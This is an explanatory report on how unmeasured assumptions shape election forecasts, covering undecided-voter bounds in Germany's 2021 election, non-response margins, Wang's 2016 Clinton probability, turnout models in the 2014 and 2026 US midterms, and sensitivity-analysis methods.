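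Kreiss and Augustin (2021), in *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-Election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, describe three separate samples polled with the company Civey before the German federal election of September 2021. Civey first asked people whether they were certain of their choice. Those who were not could list every party they were still considering. Kreiss and Augustin call this list a consideration set. Two months before the vote, 1,311 of 5,076 respondents (26%) were undecided. The share fell to 837 of 5,001 (17%) a month before and to 533 of 4,730 (11%) in the last week. In that final sample, the largest undecided groups were 70 people choosing between the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens, and 69 choosing between the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the liberal FDP.

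A party's lower bound counts the respondents who named only that party. Its upper bound also counts those who were considering it along with other parties. For example, 7.8% of the weighted sample named only the FDP, and another 6.0% were considering it along with other parties, so its bounds are 7.8% and 13.8%. Kreiss and Augustin call these Dempster bounds, after the statistician Arthur Dempster.

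The table compares the bounds with the election result. The study covers only the six parties likely to win seats, so the last column shows their official vote shares rescaled to add up to 100%. The fourth column uses the study's extra assumption that between 20% and 80% of the people considering a party choose it.

| Party | Undecided voters dropped (%) | Bounds (%) | With the 20–80% assumption (%) | Result (%) |
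|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 29.2 | 26.0–33.6 | 27.5–32.1 | 28.1 |
| CDU/CSU | 26.7 | 23.8–30.2 | 25.0–28.9 | 26.4 |
| Greens | 18.3 | 16.3–22.1 | 17.4–20.9 | 16.2 |
| FDP | 8.8 | 7.8–13.8 | 9.0–12.6 | 12.6 |
| AfD (far right) | 11.0 | 9.7–12.1 | 10.2–11.6 | 11.3 |
| The Left | 4.8 | 4.3–7.1 | 4.9–6.5 | 5.4 |

The fourth column shows recalculated upper limits because the published ones seem to contain an error. The study reports an upper limit of 25.4% for the CDU/CSU, but adding 80% of the people considering the party to its lower bound of 23.8% gives 28.9%.

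The upper bounds add up to 119%, so the parties could not all have reached them. Each undecided person counts towards the upper bound of every party on their list but can vote for only one.

Five of the six results fell within the bounds, and the Greens finished 0.1 points below theirs. No split of the undecided voters can explain that miss, because the lower bound is what the Greens would get if none of those voters chose them. Sampling error can easily explain it, since the margin is about one point either way for a party of this size. The 20–80% assumption narrows the Greens' interval and increases the miss to 1.2 points, as we would expect from Manski's law.

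Excluding undecided voters made the estimate for the FDP almost 4 points too low. The bounds included the party's result, but they were 6 points apart. If the rest of the poll was right, four in five of the people considering the FDP must have voted for it. Civey may also have reached too few committed FDP voters, and we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is correct.

Kreiß and Augustin published the study one day before the election, without peer review, to test the methods before anyone knew the outcome, according to Kreiß's doctoral dissertation, *Contributions to Modeling with Set-Valued Data* (2023). The comparison is therefore a fair test, although it covers only one election.

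### A single forecast from the same lists

Kreiss and Augustin also made a forecast with one number per party. They assumed that undecided people choose among the parties they are considering in the same proportions as decided people of the same age, sex, type of area and other characteristics. If 30% of decided people with a certain profile support the SPD and 20% support the Greens, an undecided person with that profile who is considering only those two parties counts as 0.6 of a vote for the SPD and 0.4 for the Greens. This resembles the method Sides used in 2012, except that nobody can choose a party they have ruled out.

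The resulting forecast was no more accurate overall than one that dropped undecided voters. It moved the FDP's estimate closer to the party's result, from 8.8% to 9.2%, but moved the estimates for the SPD (30.0%) and the Greens (18.6%) further from those parties' results.

One likely reason is that the personal characteristics were weak predictors of how people vote. In *Untersuchung von unentschlossenen Wählern*, a master's thesis on the same surveys, Kellerer (2022) used twelve such characteristics to predict the choices of decided respondents. In the survey a month before the election, the predictions were right 30% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing "SPD" for everyone.

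Kellerer also found a problem with the number of undecided voters. Civey had about 25,000 responses in that survey, from which it drew a sample of 5,000 to match the electorate more closely. About a quarter of the full group were undecided, but only 13% of the sample were. Other surveys also differed from Civey's sample, including one cited in DW's *German election* (2021). In that survey, from the last days of the campaign, four in ten people planning to vote had yet to pick a party. Bounds don't require an assumption about how undecided voters will split, but they still depend on the pollster's count of those voters. If the true share was twice what Civey's sample showed, the bounds should have been roughly twice as far apart.

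### Why coalitions have narrower bounds

German parties rarely win a majority alone, so the practical question is which parties can form a government together. A voter choosing between the SPD and the Greens adds to the uncertainty about each party's share, but that vote is certain to count toward the two parties' combined share.

Suppose that out of 100 respondents, 30 choose the SPD, 20 the Greens and 40 other parties. Another 6 are choosing between the SPD and the Greens, and 4 between the Greens and the FDP. The SPD would then get between 30 and 36 votes, and the Greens between 20 and 30. An SPD–Green coalition would get at least 56, because the 6 people choosing between its members will support one of them, and at most 60. The coalition's range is 4 points wide, compared with 6 for the SPD and 10 for the Greens. Voters choosing between a coalition party and an outside party still widen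 the coalition's range, so the gain in precision depends on how many people are choosing between partners.

Kreiss and Augustin examined nine possible coalitions and found that two would have at least half of the seats however the undecided voted, while at least six could reach half if the undecided favored them. At least four of the nine therefore depended on undecided voters for a majority.

The study shows the coalition bounds as bars without figures, but the party figures indicate which coalitions these were. A coalition's lower bound is at least the sum of its members' lower bounds. That sum is 66.1% for the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens and 57.6% for the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP, so these two had secure majorities. Four other coalitions were close to the line:

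- SPD, Greens and FDP (50.1%)
- CDU/CSU and SPD (49.8%)
- CDU/CSU, Greens and FDP (47.9%)
- SPD, Greens and the Left (46.6%)

By this arithmetic, the first of the four coalitions should also have counted as secure, even without the people who were choosing between its members, so the study's count of two looks one too low. This makes little practical difference, because sampling error alone could shift the measured support for a coalition of this size by more than a point.

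On election day, the first three of these coalitions won between 54% and 57% of the six-party vote, and the SPD, Greens and FDP later formed the government. The SPD, Greens and the Left won 49.7%, just short of a majority. Without an assumption about how undecided voters would split, the poll a week earlier could not have shown whether this coalition would win a majority.

### Asking for percentages

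A consideration set records which parties a person might choose, but not how likely they are to choose each one. Manski has long proposed that pollsters ask for those likelihoods directly. In *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski (2010) asked members of the American Life Panel, an internet survey run by the research organization RAND, for the percent chance that they would vote. They also asked respondents for the percent chance that, if they did vote, they would choose Barack Obama, and likewise for John McCain and for someone else.

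A respondent who reports a 75% chance of voting, and a 60% chance of choosing Obama if she votes, has a 45% chance of voting for Obama. A pollster can add up these figures across respondents to estimate each candidate's vote, without having to classify people as decided or undecided, or as likely or unlikely voters, or use a separate rule to allocate the undecided.

Delavande and Manski asked the percentage questions alongside ordinary verbal ones every two weeks from early August to late October 2008, and in November asked people how they had voted. Percentages predicted the vote better than verbal answers in early August but worse in late October. At every stage, the two together predicted it better than either alone, and adding a person's earlier answers improved the predictions further. People who consistently favoured or opposed Obama voted almost exactly as expected, while the undecided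 and those who had wavered were harder to predict.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary respondents can answer such questions. Kreiß prefers consideration sets partly because not everyone can provide a full set of probabilities and asking for one takes longer. Delavande and Manski report that most people have little difficulty once an interviewer or questionnaire has introduced the idea. Over 99% of participants in the mid-September survey answered the questions, which shows that they were willing to give numbers. Only the comparison with later votes shows that those numbers were informative.

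Percent-chance questions measure part of what a forecaster would otherwise have to assume about s. But people may misjudge their own chances, and a pollster learns by how much only after the election. The answers also don't show how far undecided voters will move together. If a million people each report a 50% chance of choosing A and decide independently, A will get very close to half of them. But a late scandal could push most of them the same way, even if they had given the same answers. The questions therefore help estimate the middle of the plausible range for s, but are much less useful for estimating its width.

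They also don't account for people who never take the survey. About 90% of the panel members in the study reported voting, compared with a national turnout of about 62%. Delavande and Manski attribute most of this gap to the kind of people on the panel, and some to people saying they voted when they hadn't.

### Bounds for people who never respond

Pollsters usually handle non-response by weighting. This corrects for a shortage of young men in the sample, for example, but it assumes that the young men who responded vote like those who did not. Dominitz and Manski show that without some assumption about non-respondents, knowing people's age, sex or education does not narrow the bounds.

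The bounds themselves follow the same logic as those for undecided voters. As before, r is the fraction of people who respond and q the fraction who do not. If m is Trump's share among respondents and λ his unknown share among everyone else, his share overall is

r × m + q × λ.

If λ can be anything from 0 to 1, the bounds are q apart. If the pollster can defend a narrower range, from λ₀ to λ₁, they are q × (λ₁ − λ₀) apart. Dominitz and Manski combine this with sampling error in what they call the total margin of error, defined as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. For an estimate halfway between the bounds, it is

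½ × √(r²/N + q² × (λ₁ − λ₀)²),

where N is the number of respondents.

For the *Times*/Siena poll, interviewers called more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 responses, a response rate of about 1.4%. Excluding undecided respondents, Trump had 54.4%. The next table gives the estimate and its total margin of error under four assumptions about the 98.6% who did not respond.

| Assumption about people who did not respond | Estimate of Trump's share | Total margin of error (points) |
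|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 |
| Trump's share among them is between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% | 5.1 |
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 |

The second row is based on evidence that about two-thirds of voters identify with a party and divide almost evenly between the two. The third is based on a suggestion that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to answer polls. The last row uses the conventional assumption, and multiplying its 1.3 points by 1.96 gives the usual ±2.5.

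The estimate and its margin both depend on what we assume about non-respondents. Under the conventional assumption, Trump has a clear lead. If we allow for his support among non-respondents being up to 10 points lower, the estimate puts him slightly behind, and the poll no longer shows who is ahead.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Few people would find a poll result of 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, useful. Support could be near either limit only if nearly everyone who didn't answer the phone supported the same candidate, which nobody believes. Kreiss and Augustin similarly argue that undecided voters are very unlikely to all choose the same way, which is why they added the 20–80% assumption.

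The widest bounds also leave out evidence from past elections. Gelman estimates that errors other than sampling roughly double a poll's stated margin. For the *Times*/Siena poll, that would mean a total error of about 2.6 points instead of 1.3. If non-response caused all of the extra error, Dominitz and Manski's method would reproduce it by letting respondents and non-respondents differ by at most a little over 2 points in either direction. By comparison, the 10-point allowance in the third row looks cautious and the first row looks extreme.

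The objection is weaker for undecided voters because there are far fewer of them. In a US presidential race with 3% undecided, the bounds on a candidate's share are 3 points apart, which is less than the usual range of polling error. Even in Germany, with 11% undecided, the bounds were narrow enough to establish that some coalitions would have a majority. They were much less useful two months earlier, when 26% were undecided.

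The defence of wide bounds for non-response is that they show how much a poll's margin of error depends on assumptions. The interviews in the *Times*/Siena poll are the same in every row of the table, so the whole reduction from 49.3 points to 1.3 comes from what the pollster assumes about people who were never interviewed. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to report the total margin of error as standard, which would require them to state that assumption. A pollster who thinks past elections justify a margin of 2.6 points can still publish it, and readers who also see the 49.3 will know that the smaller figure relies on the record of earlier polls as well as the 1,532 interviews.

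## Which other unmeasured assumptions have decided an election forecast?

Besides how undecided voters will split, a forecaster has to assume how far the polls could all be wrong in the same direction, what to expect of the race before seeing any polls, and who will vote. For each of these assumptions, at least one forecaster or pollster has published results under several alternatives, so we can see how much the choice mattered.

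### One parameter behind Princeton's 99%

In the last days of the 2016 campaign, Sam Wang's forecasting site, the Princeton Election Consortium, gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70% from much the same polls. Two days before the vote, Wang explained his calculation in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016).

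He took the median of recent polls in each state, worked out Clinton's chance of winning that state, and combined the states into a distribution of electoral votes. From this he calculated the Meta-Margin, his term for how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. It was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour.

To turn the Meta-Margin into a probability, Wang had to assume how far the result might land from it because of shared polling error. He used a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a curve like the normal distribution but with fatter tails, which makes large misses less improbable. That left only the width of the curve to choose, and he called estimating it "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". If σ is the width in points of margin, Clinton's chance is

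P = F(2.6/σ),

where F(x) is the probability that a draw from the t-distribution falls below x. For example, a width of 1.1 points gives F(2.36), or 95%, which is also the figure in Wang's post. The table repeats the calculation for other widths.

| Assumed error σ (points of margin) | Clinton's chance | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Wang's published forecast |
| 0.8 | 98% | Wang's published forecast |
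| 1.1 | 95% | Wang's "less aggressive" assumption |
| 1.5 | 91% | The lowest probability Wang thought his method could plausibly give |
| 2 | 86% | The minimum he adopted for 2020 |
| 4 | 72% | His later estimate of FiveThirtyEight's error |
| 5 | 68% | His example of a very large polling error |

The first two rows use 0.5 and 0.8 points because the post mentions both as the error behind the published forecast. The fat tails made the forecast more cautious. With a normal distribution, a width of 0.8 points would have given Clinton a 99.9% chance of winning.

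Wang published several of these alternatives himself. He told readers that a less aggressive estimate would give 91–93%, and that an error of 5 points would lower his forecast to about FiveThirtyEight's. In an update, he accepted that 1.1 points was more reasonable but did not change the headline probability.

He gave two reasons. One was that changing the calculation so late "would not be kosher". That rule is sensible because a forecaster who adjusts a parameter just before a vote can produce almost any answer, but it would still have allowed him to show the alternatives next to the headline forecast.

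His other reason was that the site was meant to help activists decide where to spend their time and money. He considered the presidential race settled whether Clinton's chance was 91% or 99%, and thought activists would do more good in Senate and House campaigns. One reader replied that the two figures are quite different over several elections. Over four elections, the chance that at least one favourite loses is about one in three if each has a 91% chance of winning, and 4% if each has a 99% chance. The advice to activists also depended on the parameter, because the presidential race was still worth their effort if Clinton's chance was 68%.

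### Why the error looked small

Wang had evidence that polling errors were small. In recent presidential elections, his final snapshot of the polls had come within a few electoral votes of the result, which he equated to an error of less than one point. Another comparison, of six presidential elections, gave a typical error of 0.6 points. He also noticed that winners tended to beat their final Meta-Margin, which suggested that errors were less likely to hurt the front-runner, although he thought the sample was too small to be sure. He knew of no precedent for a 5-point error against the front-runner across all the state polls.

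We can roughly estimate the typical miss from six elections, but we can learn little about how often a bad one occurs. Wang also used the Meta-Margin's movement over time to measure the error that states have in common. This movement captures swings that affect many states at once, but it misses a polling bias that stays constant throughout a campaign, because that bias shifts the Meta-Margin by the same amount every day.

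In 2016 almost all the swing-state polls overstated Clinton's support by 2 to 6%, according to Quanta Magazine (2016). Clinton needed about 0.8 more points of margin in every state to tie Wisconsin and draw level in the Electoral College, so the Meta-Margin was off by roughly 3.4 points. With a curve 0.8 points wide, the chance of a miss at least that large against Clinton was about 1%, and with a curve 4 points wide it was 23%. The result is strong evidence against the narrow curve, though a single result cannot prove a probability wrong.

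In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead*, written as the last results came in, Wang said he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five. In a December post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), he said he had chosen the final value for this error in July, when it seemed a minor parameter. His model allowed for a shared error of 3 points earlier in the campaign and reduced it as the election approached, which is why Clinton's probability of winning rose.

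In the same post, Wang estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about 4 points and said that the two sites had very similar margins. Putting 4 points into his formula gives Clinton a 72% chance of winning. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave her 71%, the low end of the 71% to over 99% range that Kennedy and colleagues (2018) report for that year's forecasts. The assumed uncertainty alone can therefore account for almost the entire gap between the two sites.

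The close match may be partly a coincidence, because FiveThirtyEight's model also differed in structure. It simulated errors specific to a region or demographic group as well as national ones (FiveThirtyEight, 2016). Clinton's lead did not hold up well in these simulations because she was polling weakly in several Midwestern states whose results were likely to move together. Wang's formula has only one national error and cannot represent that weakness separately.

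For 2020, Wang set a minimum error of 2 points. In a later letter on the Princeton Election Consortium site, he said that this would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016, "which seems about right". The table gives 86% for the same error because it uses the Meta-Margin Wang published two days before the vote, 2.6 points, while the letter uses 1.1. Assuming a 2-point error would have been a large improvement on 0.8, but with the 2.6-point margin Clinton would still have been a strong favourite.

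As in the worked election, a wider curve only moves the favourite's chance towards 50%, so no value of σ could have made Trump the favourite, but polls that overstated Clinton's lead by enough could have. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* illustrates this with a hypothetical state, similar to Michigan, where Clinton led by 3.5 points. One simple model gave her a 70% chance and another gave her 99%. If the polls overstated her lead by 2 points, her chances fell to 59% and 84%. If they overstated it by 4 points, her chances fell to 47% and 37%. Both models have the same break-even value, an error equal to her 3.5-point lead.

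### A lower starting point for Obama in 2012

A forecaster's prior for the result can matter a great deal early in a campaign, when there are few polls and many voters can still change their minds. In Votamatic's *Sensitivity to Prior Assumptions* (2012), Drew Linzer tested this on his own forecast of the 2012 race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

Linzer's prior came from a historical model that predicted Obama would win 52.7% of the national two-party vote, one point less than in 2008. He considered this baseline the main reason his forecast gave Obama more than a 95% chance of winning. To see what would happen if the baseline was too high, he reran the model with it one point lower and then two points lower.

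| Obama's baseline share of the two-party vote | Obama's chance of winning | Median forecast of his electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 97% | 328 |
| 51.7% | 89% | 314 |
| 50.7% | 81% | 303 |

Reducing the baseline by 2 points raised Romney's chance from 3% to 19%. Obama was still the clear favourite because he was well ahead in the polls in states such as Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the model used those polls to correct a pessimistic baseline. The same test should produce a narrower range late in a campaign, when the model has many more polls.

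Linzer also compared his forecast with Nate Silver's at FiveThirtyEight, which gave Obama a 65% chance and Romney 35%. That 65% was well below the lowest figure in the table, so a baseline 2 points lower could not explain the disagreement. In both forecasts, the most likely result was 332 electoral votes for Obama. But Silver's simulations also included a long tail of bad results for Obama, some with fewer than 150 electoral votes, which accounted for much of Romney's chance.

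Linzer doubted the tail, but a reader replied that it made sense so early in the campaign, since a scandal or disaster could still upset the race. The reader argued that even if such an event came only once in fifty years, it would justify putting about 4% of the probability in each tail. Nobody could measure that chance from the 2012 polls, and Linzer's reruns did not vary it, although it was the assumption that separated his forecast from Silver's. The range from 81% to 97% therefore covered only uncertainty about the baseline.

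Obama won by 3.9 points and took 332 electoral votes. His share of the two-party vote, about 52%, fell between Linzer's first two baselines. The result fits the original forecast well, but all three runs and Silver's forecast had an Obama victory as the likely outcome, so it is weak evidence about which probability was right.

### Pew's turnout test on the 2014 midterms

Polls include many people who won't vote. A pollster can ask respondents whether they will, but people overstate their intentions, so most American pollsters use a likely-voter model near an election. One common version uses questions about respondents' plans, voting history and interest in politics to rank them by how likely they seem to vote. The pollster then predicts turnout and keeps only that fraction of respondents, starting from the top of the ranking. Other versions keep everyone but give more weight to people with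 a higher chance of voting.

Nobody knows before an election how many people will vote, so the turnout prediction is an unmeasured parameter. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2016) varies this prediction for a survey taken before the 2014 midterms. The researchers ranked registered voters with the Perry-Gallup method, a standard version of the cutoff approach, and calculated the result at each level of turnout.

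| Assumed turnout of registered voters | Equivalent turnout of the general public | Republican lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | 3 |
| 45% | 33% | 5 |

All three rows use the same interviews. Republican supporters were more likely to rank near the top, so the party's lead grew as the cutoff became stricter. If we apply the 4-point standard deviation from the worked election in the first section, the Republicans' chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% in the first row to 77% in the second and 89% in the third.

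Pew could check the answer because it had matched its respondents to official records of who voted. The Republican lead among those who voted was closest to the 3 points in the middle row. That row also matches national turnout, which was about 36% of eligible citizens. It seems, then, that a pollster who had predicted turnout correctly would have had the right cutoff.

People who answer surveys vote more than people who don't. In Pew's sample, 63% of the registered voters had actually voted, so the appropriate cutoff was about 60%, which produced a tie. The 50% cutoff excluded many real voters but still came closer to the truth, presumably because the ranking method had another error in the opposite direction. To choose the cutoff correctly, a pollster has to know both the turnout and how much the sample overrepresents voters. Pew concluded that the overrepresentation is difficult to know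 for any given sample, and most surveys probably have the same bias to some degree.

### The polling miss of 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the polls correctly pointed to a Democratic victory but understated its size. Pew Research Center (2026) calculated that the polls gave the Democrats a lead of nearly 9 points in the national House vote, while the count as of 11 November put it at a little under 14, an error of 4.7 points. Across 27 races for governor and the Senate, polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by 8 to 9 in the Senate races in Texas, Georgia and North Carolina.

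Analysts disagree about how unusual this polling miss was. The headline of Rothschild (2026) is *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, but Morris (2026) ranks the miss fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Morris calculates an average error of 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8. The rankings probably differ because the two analysts counted different races. Campbell (2026) argues in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief* that the polls largely succeeded because they anticipated who would win. That standard is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know the winner, but it doesn't help much with close contests, where a 4-point error often changes the favourite.

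G. Elliott Morris, who publishes the newsletter Strength In Numbers and conducts polls with the company Verasight, thinks that pollsters interviewed a representative group of people but made the results too Republican when they selected likely voters. He compared the two figures that some pollsters publish from the same interviews, one for all registered voters and one for likely voters. He found 32 such pairs from the last three weeks of the campaign. The likely-voter figure was more Republican in 25 of them, and in those 25 it missed the result by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure.

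The choice of these 25 polls exaggerates the damage. Nearly all polls that year erred in the Republicans' favour, so a likely-voter model that moved a poll further towards the Republicans was almost certain to make it worse. The averages leave out the other seven polls, in which the model made no difference or favoured the Democrats, and some of these may have become more accurate. Even so, the models moved 25 of 32 polls towards the Republicans, which was the wrong direction for the election as a whole.

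The comparison also doesn't show how much of the error came from turnout. If all the errors favoured the Republicans, the likely-voter models added 1.8 points to the error, and the other 2.6 points are unexplained. But a registered-voter figure also depends on a turnout assumption, because it counts people who will stay at home as voters. If Democrats turned out at a higher rate than Republicans, some of the remaining 2.6 points also came from turnout.

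### How a turnout ratio changes the result

Morris measured the turnout difference directly with what he calls a turnout ratio. For votes in 2024, this is the percentage of Kamala Harris's voters who voted again in 2026 divided by the same percentage for Trump's voters. At a ratio of 1, the returning voters would have favoured Trump by 1.5 points, his winning margin in 2024. According to the Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted, the 2026 electorate had favoured Harris by about 5 points. Morris calculates that this requires a ratio of about 1.14.

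He weighted respondents in his own final poll by how likely they said they were to vote, which implied that 86% of Harris voters and 81% of Trump voters would return, a ratio of 1.06. When he kept only the respondents who said they would definitely vote, the ratio rose to 1.14. J.L. Partners, another polling company, estimated that 35% of Trump's voters and 22% of Harris's stayed home, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026). Those estimates put the ratio of return rates at 1.20.

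We can use these ratios to build a sensitivity table for the House vote. Among people in Morris's final poll who definitely planned to vote, Harris voters favoured the Democrats by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters favoured the Republicans by 89% to 9%. The table keeps those preferences fixed and changes only the turnout ratio. It leaves out people who did not vote in 2024. They favoured the Democrats heavily, so including them would raise the Democratic lead in every row.

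| Turnout ratio | Source of the ratio | How returning voters voted in 2024 | Democratic House lead among them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Equal turnout | Trump +1.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.06 | Morris's final poll | Harris +1.4 | 8.7 |
| 1.14 | Morris's estimate from the Voter Poll | Harris +5.0 | 11.9 |
| 1.20 | J.L. Partners | Harris +7.6 | 14.2 |

Raising the ratio from 1.06 to 1.14 adds 3.2 points to the Democratic lead, even if no voter changes their mind. In a tied race with a standard deviation of 4 points, that would raise the Democrat's chance of winning from 50% to 79%. Before the election, pollsters had no reliable way to choose between the two ratios. Morris could tell which of his two versions was better only because he knew the result.

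A pollster can also choose a ratio without realizing it. If it weights its likely voters to match the 2024 result, it has set the ratio to 1. Morris avoided this by weighting all adults to the 2024 result and letting turnout vary. Pew Research Center's newsletter *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that almost 70% of national polls now weight on party affiliation or a previous vote. Such weighting has made recent polls modestly more accurate, but it can make an election look too much like the last one. Pew thinks it might have contributed to the 2026 miss.

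Individual voters' past behaviour also misled pollsters. Morris believes that the likely-voter models relying most on voting history did worst, because they discounted people who vote only occasionally. He cites Joy Wilke of the Democratic polling firm BlueLabs, who said that infrequent voters favoured Trump by 7 or 8 points in 2024 and the Democrats by 16 in 2026. A model that gave these voters less weight would have overstated Democratic support in 2024 and understated it in 2026.

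### How far to trust the turnout explanation

Morris wrote this analysis about a week after the election, and he has a stake in the answer. He had said in September that polls might underestimate the Democrats, and an explanation based on turnout implies less of a problem with pollsters' samples than one based on missing Democrats. His benchmark, the Voter Poll, is itself a survey and relies on people reporting their 2024 vote correctly. He also points out that his test would not detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and were less willing to answer polls.

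Other pollsters have given Morris partial support. Doug Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, said that his company's data were about right on people switching sides but overestimated Republican turnout and underestimated turnout among younger and minority voters. J.L. Partners attributed 10 points of the 15-point swing since 2024 to turnout and 5 to switching. But that finding concerns why the Democrats did better than in 2024, whereas Morris was asking why they did better than in the polls. A pollster could measure a large turnout effect correctly and still miss a smaller change in opinion. In *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout* (2026), Morris rejects the idea that Democrats won only because Republicans stayed home, and cites long-running survey questions on which opinion moved towards the Democrats.

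Kellner (2026) puts more of the blame on how polls measured people's preferences in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*. He compares the polls with a *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters, in which the Democrats led by 41 points among people under 30. Polls that published figures by age put that lead at around 20 points. He attributes about half of the national error to this group and argues that most of the rest came from black and Asian voters. In the *Times* analysis, the Democrats led by 80 points among black voters and 30 among Asian voters, compared with about 65 and 20 in the polls.

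These gaps do not rule out turnout as the cause. If young people who vote regularly are less Democratic than those who vote only occasionally, a likely-voter model that discounts the occasional voters will understate the Democratic lead among the young, even if every respondent reported their preference accurately. To separate the two explanations, analysts would need the polls' figures for all young registered voters as well as for the likely ones.

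Pew considered it "way too early" to identify the causes. In mid-November Morris was still waiting for states to publish the files that record who voted. Pollsters will be able to use those files to check which of their respondents turned out, as Pew did for 2014. The files do not record how anyone voted, so pollsters will still need surveys to estimate the preferences of the occasional voters they discounted.

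## How should a forecaster choose and vary the plausible values?

Every sensitivity range depends on the range of plausible values the forecaster chooses. The election example used values of s from 0.3 to 0.7 for illustration, but in practice a forecaster has to justify such limits. Forecasters usually base them on past cases, expert judgement, measurements of a related quantity, and logical constraints.

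### Where a plausible range can come from

There are often too few past cases to set a plausible range, though they seem the most objective source. A forecaster who took the range for 2016 from Pew's four earlier callback studies would have made it far too narrow, because the 16-point margin for Trump among people whose answers changed was more than twice the largest margin in those studies.

A miss of this kind is fairly likely even when nothing unusual is happening. If five elections come from the same process, the fifth has a two-in-five chance of falling outside the range of the first four. With n past cases the chance is 2/(n + 1), so a forecaster needs 39 past cases to reduce it to 5%. The formula also does not measure how far outside the range a miss will fall.

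When the current case is unusual, past cases may not apply at all. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes this problem at Cornell University in June 2020, when modellers had to predict how many people would be infected if students returned to campus. Nobody had yet accurately measured several key inputs in college populations, so the modellers set plausible ranges from the information they had. Their predictions were sensitive to those inputs.

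Experts can fill such gaps, although the exact limits they suggest are often arbitrary. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) varied one input of an epidemic model, the amount of contact within households once schools and universities close, by 20% above and below its default value. They had expert support for that range but acknowledge that 15% would have been just as reasonable. Experts who start from a default value may also stay too close to it.

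A related measurement is useful only if it tracks the unmeasured parameter closely. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, simulated the coronavirus epidemic under several sets of assumptions. Many sets produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but implied very different numbers of infected and immune people. A modeller who checked only deaths and admissions could not have told which set was right. Election forecasters take a similar risk when they use late deciders in exit polls to estimate how undecided voters split.

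Logical limits are the safest source of plausible values. The fraction of undecided voters who choose A has to lie between 0 and 1, and using that whole interval gives the bounds discussed earlier. Such bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion, and some parameters, such as the length of a delay, have no logical upper limit. Logical limits are still a good place to start, because the forecaster then has to give evidence for every value excluded, rather than only for the values added around a favourite one.

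### Varying one parameter at a time

In the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, the forecaster sets one parameter at a time to each end of its range, holds the others at their central values, and records the output. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from that one parameter.

This method misses interactions, which occur when the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. The worked election assumed that all the undecided people vote. Suppose instead that only a fraction t of them do. A's margin, in points of everyone polled, is then

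margin = 2 + 8t(2s − 1).

Let s range from 0.3 to 0.7 and t from 0 to 1, with central values of 0.5 for both.

| Fraction of undecided people who vote (t) | Margin if s = 0.3 | Margin if s = 0.5 | Margin if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| 1 | −1.2 | +2.0 | +5.2 |

A forecaster who varies one parameter at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column. In the middle column the margin is always 2 points, so turnout among the undecided seems irrelevant. In the middle row A always leads, with a 54% to 82% chance of winning if the standard deviation is still 4 points. The forecaster would wrongly conclude that A is the favourite whatever the undecided do, when B leads if all of them vote and 70% choose B. Across the whole table, A's chance of winning ranges from 38% to 90%.

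Varying one parameter at a time misses more of the plausible combinations as the number of parameters grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture three plausible ranges as the sides of a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one parameter at a time from the middle reaches the centre of each face but never a corner. All the points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube. With ten parameters, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube.

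That percentage illustrates the problem but does not measure the error in any particular analysis. If the output is a linear function of the parameters, changing one parameter has the same effect whatever values the others take, and the simple method finds all the effects correctly. But Saltelli and colleagues judged only 7% of the models they reviewed to be clearly linear and 61% to be clearly nonlinear, with the rest unclear.

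The review covered 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 19 fields, all published since 2012. The researchers varied one factor at a time in 34% of the papers and several together in 41%. The other 25% were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these should represent good practice in each field, so they expect less-cited papers to be no better.

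They also suggest that modellers still change one input at a time because they trust their central values, because a model is more likely to crash when several inputs change at once, and because changing them together can produce an inconveniently wide range of results. In medicine, researchers often vary all inputs together to calculate the total uncertainty, but then go back to changing one at a time to decide which inputs matter.

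### Dividing the variance among the parameters

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together. The forecaster gives each one a probability distribution over its plausible range, draws many combinations and runs the model on each. For example, the Cornell modellers ran their model on 2,000 combinations drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws from every slice.

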